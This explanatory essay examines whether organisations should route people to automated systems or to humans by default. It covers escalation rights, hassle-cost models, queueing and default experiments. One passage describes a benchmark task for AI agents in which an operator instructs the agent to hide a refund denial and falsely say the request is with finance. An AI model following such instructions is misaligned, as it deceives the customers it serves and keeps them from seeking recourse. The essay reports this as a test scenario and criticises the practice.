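# Machine first or human first: how defaults shape the right to reach a human

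## What it means to default to a machine or to a human

Companies and public agencies use automated systems to answer people and to make decisions about them. A shop puts a chatbot on its help page, a bank puts a menu in front of its phone line, and an immigration department uses software to sort visa applications. Most of these organisations also employ people who could do the same work, so they have to decide whether someone who states no preference gets the machine or a human. Under a *machine default*, the person gets the machine unless they ask for a human. Under a *human default*, the person gets a human unless they choose the machine. A machine default may or may not come with an *escalation right*, an entitlement to move a contact or a decision from the automated system to a human.

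In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott recounts a case from that year that shows the difference. Hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account. When she asked the company for help, its automated assistant replied that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, but the assistant kept repeating the offer. She also wrote to PayPal's executive office and heard nothing. She got her $125 back after Elliott contacted the company for her, two weeks into the affair.

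PayPal defaulted to a machine, so Pollick had to ask for a human and keep asking. Under a human default, an employee would have taken her complaint at the start without her having to ask. PayPal could still have offered the bot to customers who preferred not to queue. But Pollick might not have got her money any faster, because the queue could have been long and the employee might have had no authority to pay her.

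The usual vocabulary makes the two rules easy to confuse. A customer who "opts in to a human" and one who "opts out of automation" are doing the same thing under the same rule, since both start with the machine and must act to leave it. *Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback*, part of the Biden White House's 2022 blueprint for automated systems, calls for letting people "opt out from automated systems" and deal with a human instead. This is a machine default with an exit. Under a human default, the person opts out of the human. When the wording is unclear, it helps to ask what happens to someone who does nothing.

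### Designs between the two poles

*Active choice* has no default. The person must pick a human or a machine before going on, for example on a first screen with two equal buttons and no way to skip them. The idea comes from research on American workplace retirement plans, where Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, described it as "no default and compulsory choice". They found that when an employer made new hires decide, the share who enrolled at the start was 28 percentage points higher than under the standard opt-in procedure. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3653* (2025), as introduced, comes close to active choice for customer service. It would have businesses offer a human at the start of a call or chat, but customers would not have to respond to the offer. Active choice also takes effort. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Default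 Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, points out that a default spares people from having to choose, and he treats the decision between the two as a matter of weighing their advantages and drawbacks.

*Automatic escalation* hands the person over to a human without any request, after an event such as a refusal, a second failed attempt or a sign of anger. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which Alibaba tried a version of this on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. An AI system handled 11,069 routine chats while human workers supervised. Monitoring software passed 44.1% of the chats to the supervisor because the request was beyond the system's abilities, and another 8.6% because it detected frustration or doubt in the customer. Supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in another 12.3%. The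 remaining 35.0% ended without a human taking over.

What triggers the hand-over to a human seems to matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a human had handled from the start. Chats that the software escalated for technical reasons took 19.1% longer, but customers rated them about as highly and came back with the same problem about as often. Chats escalated because of frustration took 40.8% longer, repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points, and ratings fell by 0.93 on a five-point scale. Those hand-overs tended to come late in the conversation, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages. The researchers attribute much of the worse outcome to the timing. That is plausible, but customers who get angry may also have harder problems to begin with, which matching cannot fully rule out.

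Under an *asymmetric default*, the machine may decide in the person's favour, but a human must confirm any decision against them. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes a similar arrangement. For visitor record applications, a tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends all others to an officer. Even in the routine cases, an officer runs the security checks and makes the final decision. The department's tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. Under an asymmetric default, a PayPal bot could have paid Pollick, but it would have needed a human's confirmation to turn her away.

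One weak point of the design is that the human's confirmation can be cursory. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an immigration lawyer cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. The lawyer also argues that an officer who sees a high-risk flag starts looking for reasons to refuse. The department replies that its tools do not make or alter decisions and that it trains officers to assess every file fairly.

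The other weak point is that a machine can do harm by promising more than the policy allows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, booking flights after a grandmother's death, received an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer and paid full fare, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A rule that calls in a human only for refusals would not have caught this error.

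### What people escalate, and when

People escalate to a human in two situations. In the first, a machine is failing to help them with a service, and they need a person who can listen and act. In the second, they want to challenge a decision about them, such as a rejected claim or a denied visa, and they need someone with access to the file and the power to overturn the decision.

Lawmakers have mostly treated conversations and decisions separately. California's AB 1609 covers conversations and takes effect on 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers *solely automated decisions*, those a system makes without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Pollick's problem counted as a conversation. Elliott observes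 that if an algorithm had denied her knee surgery instead of her $125, a growing number of American states would have required a licensed human to sign off on the denial. The distinction must have looked arbitrary to her, since a bot that will not process a refund has in practice refused it.

A default can also apply before the machine has done anything, during the exchange, or after there is a result. The White House blueprint called for a human at all three stages, through an opt-out beforehand, a fallback if the system fails, and an appeal against the outcome. Some laws cover only one stage, such as California's AB 578 on food delivery, which applies during the exchange. According to Contact Center Pipeline's *Your bot just became a legal problem*, it requires a human to be available when automation cannot resolve a request.

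An organisation can set a different default at each stage. A bank might answer every first contact with a bot, transfer people to a human automatically after two failed attempts, and assign a human to anyone who disputes a refusal. Bringing in a human later saves staff time, because the machine will have dealt with many people by then, but the harm may already have happened. For systems that can withhold wages or block access to health care, the White House wanted human help available immediately or, where possible, before the harm.

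### The recourse chain

What a wronged person needs is *meaningful recourse*: access, in time to matter, to a human who examines the case and has the authority to change the result. Four steps have to succeed for that to happen. The person must know they can get a human, ask for one, reach one, and then get a real review. If each share counts only the people who made it through the step before, the overall share is a product:

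share helped = (share who know) × (share of those who ask) × (share of those who reach a human) × (share of those who get a real review)

In this hypothetical example, the numbers are invented but not extreme. A machine wrongly refuses 100 people, and half of them know they can go to a human. Of those 50, 60% ask, which leaves 30. Of those 30, 80% get through, which leaves 24. Half of those, or 12 people, get a real review.

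0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12

So 12 people in 100 get help, assuming that a real review always corrects the error. The other 88 get no help, even though none of the four shares looks scandalous by itself.

A person may need to know that a machine was involved in a decision and why it produced the result it did, and both can be hard to find out. Lawyers told New Canadian Media that the records Canadian visa applicants can obtain include no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role. On the question of why, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), a paper on how people contest algorithmic decisions, argues that a right to contest is effectively meaningless for someone who cannot get the relevant information.

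Pollick knew and asked, and her chain broke at the third step. A chain can also break there without the customer noticing. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in business, includes a task in which company policy rules out a refund. The operator instructs the agent never to admit a denial and to say only that the request is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. A customer who gets that reply would reasonably stop asking and wait.

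Moffatt got one step further than Pollick, because Air Canada's staff answered the emails. In February 2023 one of them conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay. In February 2024, some fifteen months after the first refund application, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered it to pay $812.02. Businesses know that reaching a person does not guarantee reaching one who can help. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether "any live representative" would satisfy AB 1609 or only one capable of resolving the issue.

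Changing the default acts mainly on the first two terms. Under a human default nobody has to know about the human or ask for one, so both terms become 1:

1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

That is 40 people in 100 instead of 12. If the machine stayed the default but everyone who asked for a human got through and got a real review, the result would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30 people in 100, which is still lower. American school meals show the same mechanism in practice. Too few poor children were getting free lunches because the application was too difficult, so districts began enrolling them without one, which brought in up to a quarter of a million children, according to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*.

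The word "mainly" is there because the terms are not independent. A human default sends everyone to the staff, including people the machine would have satisfied, and longer queues and hastier reviews could lower the last two terms. In the example, they would have to fall to about 0.4 and 0.3 before the gain disappeared. An asymmetric default puts less strain on staff because they see only the unfavourable cases, and people facing a refusal still don't need to know that they can reach a human or ask to do so. Automatic escalation replaces the first two terms with one, the share of wronged people whose cases set off the trigger. With these numbers, it does better than the machine default if the trigger catches more than 30 in 100 of them.

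People who ask for a human under a machine default are unlikely to be typical. They may be more persistent than the rest or have stronger cases, so their success rate is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone got a human.

### Sludge, and the case for each default

How much a default matters depends on how hard it is to leave. *Sludge* is friction, such as waits, menus and forms, that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are owed. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions", so not all friction counts. Making Pollick type "Yes" four times served no purpose, whereas asking her to prove that the account was hers would have. Small obstacles stop more people than their size suggests, because people put things off and overrate the chance that they will get round to them later, a problem Sunstein (2018) discusses in *Sludge and Ordeals*.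 Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, criticises existing definitions of sludge as vague and hard to apply. Still, the concept explains why the formal default can be a misleading guide to how easily people can reach a human. A machine default with a prominent button for a human works almost like active choice, while a human default with an hour on hold will push most callers to the bot.

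The main reasons for defaulting to a machine are speed and cost. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 1609* (2026), credited chatbots with handling large volumes of routine inquiries quickly, cheaply and around the clock. In the Taobao experiment, chats that the AI finished alone were 64.6% shorter than comparable human ones, with no detectable rise in repeat contacts, though customers rated them 0.86 points lower. The workers supervising the AI also got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled entirely themselves, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their having more attention to spare. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* argues that legislators should look at whether customers get their problems solved, whoever or whatever solves them. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee,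 however, noted in its own *AB 1609* (2026) that the company keeps the savings while the customer's time is wasted.

The main reason for defaulting to a human is to protect people who do not ask for one. The White House blueprint warned that the people who have trouble with an automated system may also be the most likely to need a human. One of its examples is an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity by smartphone, with no human alternative readily available. The two camps disagree largely about who asks. A machine default sorts cases efficiently and does little harm if people with good cases reliably ask and people with weak ones don't. But if asking depends more on free time, confidence or fluency in the language, the default leaves out people with good cases.

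Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this. Economic models show when an organisation gains from making people ask, and when the effort of asking screens out the right people. Experiments measure how far a default changes choices, and a Columbia Business School summary of 58 studies reports large effects on average but none in some cases. Field records show who asks when something real is at stake. Company data cover far more contacts, but often as a *deflection rate*, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. That measure would count Pollick as a success if she had given up, while a *resolution rate*, the share in which the problem was solved, would not. Statutes and court rulings establish who formally has to ask, and studies of human reviewers deal with the last term in the chain, where Moffatt's claim failed.

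## Economic models of making people ask for a human

A company that makes people ask for a human saves staff time. It may also save money on refunds, because some people who would have got one by asking don't ask. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models this second saving. Its setting is a call centre, and the first obstacle in the model is an employee, but a bot can take the employee's place with little change to the argument.

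### Dukes and Zhu's model

The company in the model divides its complaints staff into two levels. Every complaint starts with a Level 1 agent, who may pay out only up to a limit, which can be zero. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article on the research, describes an Indian call centre that worked for a seller of language courses. The centre let Level 1 agents offer a replacement or look up an order, but forbade them to refund any money. Callers who insisted on a refund had to ring the American headquarters during business hours.

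A customer who wants more than Level 1 can give has to escalate to a manager at Level 2, which takes time and patience. In the model, this trouble is measured in money and called the *hassle cost*. The customer escalates if the extra money is worth more than the hassle. People with small losses therefore stop at Level 1, as do people who find it unusually hard or unpleasant to keep arguing.

A company can profit from making people ask for a human even if it turns down no valid claims at Level 2. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) sets out an early version of the model, in which the company must honour legitimate complaints and looks for the complaint structure that minimises payouts. That structure has more than one level, which saves money because some people with valid complaints never reach the manager who would have paid them. Dukes and Zhu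 also count the deterrence of false claims as a second gain, though only field records can show how well hassle separates valid claims from false ones.

In the early version, splitting the staff into levels pays only if hassle costs are high enough, and prices and profits rise with hassle costs. The company also gives Level 1 agents more authority when the product is expensive, presumably because a customer who is owed $900 will escalate anyway, so an extra step saves the company little.

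The Level 1 agent in the model is already a human, so making a human the default would not by itself change the result. Payouts rise only if the first person or machine to take the complaint has the authority to settle it, or if the company passes the complaint on without making the customer insist.

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay*, wrote that companies were using chatbots as Level 1 "agents". They said some of these systems judge a caller's anger from tone and pace of voice and transfer the call when the company seems likely to lose the customer. Transferring angry callers automatically favours people who lose their temper over people who stay polite, and it gives customers a reason to act angrier than they are. Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?* summarises a game-theory model of such systems by Yifan Yu and three co-authors, who found that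 very accurate emotion detection can set off a "rat race" of exaggeration, so a less accurate system sometimes does better.

These conclusions come from a model. Dukes and Zhu interviewed managers and looked at complaints departments in more than a dozen finance, technology and travel companies. But according to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), Zhu said that the two had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured customer service across industries themselves. They proved that a company *can* make more money this way, but did not estimate how many companies do it on purpose or how much those companies save. They also concede that complaints arrive at random and that no company can staff for every surge, so a long wait is not in itself evidence that the company planned it.

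The same caution applies to Dukes and Zhu's warning about discrimination. They cite surveys suggesting that older people struggle more with online complaints and that Black and Latino customers complain less than college-educated whites. If those groups face higher hassle costs, the model implies that they get less money back on average. The evidence for those higher costs comes from the surveys, and the model doesn't add to it.

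### A refund example

Suppose a company's bot wrongly denies a $60 refund to each of 1,000 customers. Their hassle costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Half the customers know they can escalate to a human, and escalation always succeeds.

Of the 500 who know they can escalate, 300 (60%) have hassle costs below $60 and find it worth doing. The company pays them $60 each, or $18,000, instead of the $60,000 it owes in total. Of the $42,000 it keeps, $30,000 is owed to people who do not know they can escalate and $12,000 to people who know but do not think it worth the trouble.

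The 300 who got their money also went through hassle equivalent to losing $30 each on average, or $9,000 in total. Nobody receives that $9,000. After subtracting it, the escalation right leaves customers as a group only $9,000 better off, when they were owed $60,000.

Small claims fare worst. If the refund were $20, only 100 of the 1,000 would escalate. If it were $100 or more, all 500 who knew would do so. Other changes to the example have these effects:

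| Change to the example | Customers who get the $60 | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $18,000 |
| Everyone knows they can escalate | 600 | $36,000 |
| Hassle costs double, to between $0 and $200 | 150 | $9,000 |
| Hassle costs halve, to between $0 and $50 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Whoever answers first can pay the refund | 1,000 | $60,000 |

In these disputes, the company saves far more from unpaid refunds than from staff time. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) cites an estimate that chatbots save companies up to $0.70 per contact. For 1,000 disputes, that is up to $700, compared with $42,000 in unpaid refunds. But most people who contact a company are not owed a refund. If the 1,000 disputes came out of 100,000 contacts, the bot would save up to $70,000 in handling costs, which is more than the company keeps by not paying refunds. So a company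 can install a bot to cut handling costs and still have a $42,000 incentive not to fix the problems it causes for people with valid claims.

### What competition changes

The example leaves out customers who walk away. Suppose the company loses $200 of future profit for each customer who leaves. It saved $60 on each of the 700 people it did not pay, so it breaks even if 30% of them leave because of the way it treated them. A cable company with no local rival might lose 5%, which would cost it $7,000 and leave it $35,000 ahead. A shop whose customers can easily switch to a competitor might lose 40%. That would cost it $56,000, and it would have done better to pay everyone.

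Dukes and Zhu also conclude that companies are more likely to use tiers in markets without much competition. They think this helps explain the complaints about airlines, cable companies and internet providers. In a University of Minnesota summary of the research, Zhu adds that companies that need customers to stay for years use fewer tiers and offer more redress, but probably charge more to cover it. A company whose customers seldom complain can also charge more and let quality slip, so a high price doesn't show that a company offers generous redress.

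Competition works this way only if customers can foresee the hassle or punish the company for it afterwards. Few people test an airline's refund process before buying a ticket. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models contracts with naive consumers, who misjudge what they are signing up to. When firms compete for these consumers, the profits disappear and the consumers are better off, but competition does not directly correct their contracts. In the refund example, suppose the company has 10,000 customers and rivals force it to give up the $42,000. It could cut its price by $4.20 for everyone and leave the bot unchanged. The 700 people who did not get their $60 would then be paying for everybody else's discount. A rival could also win customers by exposing the practice, which would help more, but it would have to persuade people to think about refunds while they are shopping.

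A second seller does not necessarily remove the gain either. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) models two firms, one of which shoppers find more easily. In the model, when returns are only a small hassle, making them slightly harder raises both firms' prices and the easier-to-find firm's profit. Shoppers return fewer products and are worse off.

### When starting with a bot is faster

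So far the bot has been nothing but an obstacle. For many people, though, it is the quicker way to get an answer, even if it fails more often than not. Kagan and colleagues model the choice as one between two routes. On the first, the customer waits in line for a live agent, who solves the problem. On the second, the customer starts with a bot at once and joins the line only if the bot fails. If *W* is the wait, *S* the time with the agent, *b* the time with the bot and *f* the probability that the bot fails, the average times are:

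live agent: W + S

bot first: b + f(W + S)

Suppose a customer waits 10 minutes for an agent and spends 5 minutes with them, while the bot takes 2 minutes and fails 60% of the time. The live route takes 15 minutes. The bot route averages 2 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 minutes, although the bot usually fails. It would remain faster until the bot's failure rate reached about 87%.

A failure rate of 60% is plausible. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people to recall a recent customer service contact, and chatbots had resolved only 34% to 42% of the requests, while live agents had resolved 79% to 87%. More than three-quarters of the chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with at most a third of those who dealt with an agent. Bots have improved since, so the failure rate may now be lower. In the researchers' experiments, people still picked the bot less often than the time formula predicts, partly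 because they dislike getting past a gatekeeper.

The average hides a split. Four in ten people finish in 2 minutes, and the other six take 17, which is 2 minutes longer than if they had gone straight to the agent. That seems a tolerable price. But now let the bot keep the people it has failed for another 10 minutes, repeating its questions and suggesting help pages, before it hands them over:

2 + 0.6 × (10 + 15) = 17 minutes

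The bot route is now slower than the live one, and the people the bot fails spend 27 minutes on it. With these numbers, the bot route is faster only if the loop lasts less than about 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The only change is that the bot takes longer to transfer people to a human; it is no worse at solving problems than before.

A company could also speed up the route by moving people up the line when the bot fails, as Kagan and colleagues recommend. If that cut their wait from 10 minutes to 4, the average would fall to 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4 minutes.

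The formula holds only if everyone stays until an agent has solved the problem. If half of the customers the bot can't help give up at once, the average time drops from 11 minutes to 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5 minutes, but three in ten customers leave without a solution. When a company reports shorter contact times or a higher deflection rate, the change may come from customers giving up.

### The queue behind a human default

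A bot also shortens the wait for people who need a human, by keeping other people out of the line. This is the congestion argument for a machine default, and a simple queue shows how strong it can be:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of people the staff can serve in an hour, arrivals are the number who contact them in an hour, and the mean time covers both waiting and service. Suppose the staff can serve 100 people an hour and a human default sends them 95. The mean time is 1/(100 − 95) of an hour, or 12 minutes. If arrivals rise to 99, the mean time becomes a full hour, five times as long, because staff who are almost always busy have little spare time to clear the line after a busy spell. At 100 arrivals or more, the line keeps growing.

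If a bot answers first and solves 40% of the 95 contacts an hour, 57 people an hour reach the staff, and the mean time falls to 1/43 of an hour, about 1.4 minutes.

Several assumptions make that figure too favourable. The formula assumes a single server, random arrivals at a steady average rate, service times that vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and customers who never hang up. A real call centre has many agents, each of whom works more slowly than the whole team does. With ten agents who average six minutes per call, the standard formula for several servers still gives a large gain, from about 16 minutes of waiting and talking without the bot to about 6 with it, nearly all of which is talking.

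Bots also tend to solve the easy cases. If the remaining calls take 40% longer than the average call used to, staff can handle only about 71 an hour, and the mean time in the single-server version is 4.2 minutes instead of 1.4.

The most important assumption is that the company keeps its staff. If it uses the bot to cut capacity from 100 an hour to 62, the mean time goes back to 12 minutes and the company gets the entire benefit. If it cuts to 60, the mean time is 20 minutes, longer than before it had a bot. In *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a company has to decide jointly how much to leave to the chatbot and how to divide limited human time among the cases it cannot resolve.

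People can now use AI themselves, which can increase arrivals. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. The researchers stress that their method cannot establish cause, but the mechanism fits the refund example, where halving the hassle costs raised the number of people who escalated from 300 to 500. An AI assistant that also told people about their rights would bring in all 1,000. Schmitz and colleagues found that a government's fastest defences are fees, limits on requests and requirements to appear in person, all of which restore the hassle and make the service harder to reach for people who need it.

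### Who gains when people give up

Whether a machine default works for customers depends a good deal on what the company gains or loses when someone gives up. The company saves some staff time and avoids any payout it would have made, but it may lose a sale or a customer.

When a customer wants to book a flight or pay a bill, the company has no payout to avoid, and it loses money if the bot fails. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) model such a business in *Customer Service Operations*. It earns revenue only when it resolves a customer's request, customers who expect bad service can go elsewhere, and a bot that fails must pass the customer to a human expert. The company decides how many live agents to hire for the front line and how good a bot to build.

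The best arrangement varies widely with costs. When bots are cheap to train and wages are low, the company employs two front-line agents alongside a bot that solves 83% of requests. At higher wages, it employs no front-line agents and builds a bot that solves 90%, still backed by the experts. When good bots are very expensive and wages are low, it uses no bot and hires seven agents, who never transfer a customer. Dada and colleagues also find that adding a bot can improve the service from live agents, since the company may have them keep working on problems they would otherwise have passed on. A company in this position has little reason to trap people in a loop, because that would delay its own revenue.

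Refunds, cancellations and insurance claims are different because the company may gain when a person gives up. It then has a reason to keep the Level 1 limit low and the loop long, and a better bot does not remove that reason. The same company can face both situations, so we would expect some to have an excellent bot for buying and a hopeless one for refunds. Public agencies do not keep a profit, but Schmitz and colleagues point to earlier research on governments that tolerate or deliberately maintain burdens that keep people from claiming.

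The congestion argument is weakest for these cases. In the queue example, the bot closes 38 contacts an hour. Suppose 10 of them are refusals, and the company sends those customers straight to a human without making them ask. The staff, who can handle 100 people an hour, then see 67 instead of 57, and the mean time rises by about 25 seconds, from 1.4 minutes to 1.8. If the company had already cut its capacity to 62 an hour, it would have to hire people back to adopt the same policy.

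## Experiments on defaults and on choosing between a bot and a person

In Dukes and Zhu's model, customers weigh the money against the hassle before deciding whether to escalate, but real people often stay with whatever they get first without weighing the options. The broadest evidence of this is a meta-analysis, summarised by Columbia Business School, of 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The estimated average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

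### How far a default shifts choices

The statistic *d* is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals differ from one another). If the results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.68 puts the average person in the group with the default above about 75% of the people in the group without it. For yes-or-no choices, a standard conversion turns *d* into an odds ratio:

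odds ratio = exp(*d* × π/√3) = exp(0.68 × 1.81) ≈ 3.4

Making an option the default would, with an average-sized effect, raise the share of people who pick it from 50% to about 77%. If 20% of a company's callers end up with a human when the machine is the default, the same effect would raise that share to about 46% when a human is the default, and the other 54% would still choose the bot.

The effect at a particular company could be quite different from the average. The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes the uncertainty about that average, and the results of single studies varied much more widely. Most studies found that people were more likely to choose an option when it was the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose it. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones.

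A default might work in at least three ways. People may take it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement), find it easier to keep than to change (ease), or feel that they already have it and would lose it by switching (endowment). Across the studies, defaults that worked through endorsement or endowment had larger effects. Ease did not explain the differences between studies, perhaps because opting out was fairly easy in most of them.

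Endorsement probably does little to keep people with a machine default. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and others in which customers disliked service bots because they saw them as a way to cut costs at the customer's expense. Customers who see bots that way are unlikely to take the default as a recommendation. Few people think of a bot as a possession they would be sorry to lose, either. If people stay with a bot they don't want, the more likely reason is effort, since the company decides how long it takes to reach a person. A human default might hold people through endowment, because a customer who already has a person on the line has something to give up.

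The average effect may also be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found an effect than one that found nothing, and a meta-analysis of published work has the same bias. In 2022 this led to a dispute over nudges, which are small changes in how people see their options and include defaults. Critics re-analysed a large collection of nudge studies, corrected for the missing results, and argued that little evidence of any average effect remained. Defenders answered that an average over such different interventions means little, and that defaults had been among the strongest of them. It seems safest to treat 0.68 as a high estimate.

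### People do leave defaults they dislike

The evidence from retirement saving is harder to attribute to publication bias, because payroll records cover whole workforces and the effects on enrolment are very large. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field research in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* and found that automatic enrolment raised the share of employees in a savings plan by 26 to 91 percentage points within the first year. In one of the studies they cover, a randomised trial at an Afghan mobile phone operator, 68% of staff with a default contribution of 5% of pay were saving after two months, compared with 28% of those with a default of zero.

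The gap between people enrolled by default and people who must sign up narrows with time. Among civilian employees of the US Army, 91% of those who joined under automatic enrolment were saving for retirement in their first six months, compared with 45% of those who had to sign up. After about four years the figures were 94% and 76%, because many of the people who had to sign up eventually did. The early gap is the better guide for refunds, because people have less time to act. Pension savers have years to catch up, while someone like Amy Pollick, whose PayPal account hackers had emptied, has days or weeks to get past a bot.

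The effect on savings is much smaller than the effect on enrolment. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income and the yearly increases raised it by 0.2%. A simple projection from employees' first year, using the assumptions of earlier research, would have put the average gain across the nine firms at 2.6% of income, compared with 0.6% in the full calculation.

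Part of the shortfall has no parallel in customer service, because it comes from employees changing jobs, forfeiting employer contributions, and cashing out 42% of their balances when they leave. Another part comes from employees opting out. In 21 plans with automatic increases, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. Earlier researchers had reported about 85%, but they mostly counted opt-outs before the first increase was due. Acceptance varies between plans, and records from the plan administrator Vanguard put it at around 60%. Even so, people who agree to something in advance evidently do not always accept it when it arrives. A customer who does not object to automated service at first may feel differently after the bot refuses a refund.

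Beshears and colleagues studied a default that most people had good reason to leave. A British firm enrolled new staff in a savings plan at 12% of pay. It added nothing to the first 12% that an employee contributed, but matched the next 6% in full. Employees could therefore save more to get the match, or save less without losing any of the employer's money. After a year only 25% were still at the default, compared with between 33% and 71% in comparable studies of plans with a 3% default. The study covered a single firm and had no comparison group without the default, so Beshears and colleagues could not measure how much the default itself changed saving.

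The same employees were much more passive about where their money went. Two-thirds of them left it in the default investment for the whole year, and most of those had changed their contribution rate. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea how much they wanted to save but little idea how to invest it, though the default investment may also have suited them.

There could be a similar difference between conversations and decisions. Someone stuck in a loop with a bot knows that they want a human, but someone who receives a machine's plausible but wrong rejection of an insurance claim may not realize it is worth contesting, and may accept it even if reaching a human takes one click.

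The employees who stayed at 12% also earned about a third less than Beshears and colleagues would have predicted from the link between pay and contributions among everyone else. This is hard to explain by low earners wanting a rate close to 12%, because those who left moved further away from it than high earners did, which suggests that it suited them less. The researchers conclude that the pattern arises at least partly because low earners face higher barriers to making an active decision, such as procrastination or a lack of financial expertise.

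So people leave a default they dislike if they can do it with a simple form and have months to send it in. If the income pattern carries over to customer service, most unhappy customers would leave a machine default with an easy exit, and those who stayed would be poorer than average. A company that looked only at the overall share of people reaching a human would miss this income difference.

### Making everyone choose

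Active choice avoids this problem by leaving nobody in a default. The pension research by Carroll and colleagues showed that making people decide gets more of them to act, but it did not involve a choice between a human and a machine. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested that choice with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires for customer service jobs. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Humans made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

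Nearly everyone in the choice group chose an interviewer, and 78% of them picked the AI. The share was 69% among people who applied in person and 82% among those who applied online. Recruiters asked in-person applicants which interviewer they wanted. Online applicants got the question with their invitation, and if they did not answer in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked, and asked them to choose. That call may have steered some people towards the AI, but convenience probably mattered more, since the AI could interview online applicants straight away, while in-person applicants were already at a site with recruiters.

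Opinions about AI affected the choice of interviewer less than one might expect. In the choice group, 65% of survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who thought it would benefit them. Many people seem content to talk to a machine when it is quick and a human will make the decision, though the result does not show that they would let the machine decide.

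The other groups suggest that, under a machine default, the number of people who object to a bot can be well below the number who would have preferred a human. When the firm assigned applicants to the AI without offering a choice, about 5% of them ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. In the choice group, 22% preferred a human. Because the firm assigned people at random, roughly the same share of the AI group would presumably have asked for a human if given the choice. Most of them seem to have gone along with the AI, although some may never have picked up the phone. Applicants who break off an interview can also lose the chance of a job, which discourages them from objecting.

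Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests that followed, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. Choosing the AI may have helped them, because the firm made job offers to 9.7% of the applicants it assigned to the AI and 8.7% of those it assigned to a human. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of the same paper, found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. But if applicants had fared better with a human, active choice would have left more of the weaker applicants with the worse option.

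An organisation can also draw conclusions about people from the choice they make. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that uses data from the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from being able to choose their interviewer if employers ignore the choice, but if employers take it into account, less able applicants are worse off than under random assignment, even when everyone understands what the employer is doing. Companies could treat requests for a human in the same way, for instance by labelling the people who make them as difficult customers. An escalation right would be worth less to people who had to worry about that.

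### Why people avoid a bot that would save them time

The AI interviewer had technical trouble in 7% of interviews. Customers remember support bots failing far more often. In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, people recalled chatbots resolving fewer than half of their requests and live agents resolving roughly four in five. They rated their satisfaction with chatbots at 2.2 out of 5 and with live agents at 3.1.

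Company records can show worse service than customers remember. In August 2024, Alibaba logged 680,676 service chats on Taobao for the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and humans handled the great majority of them. Customers came back about the same issue within seven days after 43% of the chats. Some may only have been checking on progress, but if repeat contacts are even a rough sign of failure, the survey seems to overstate how well live agents did.

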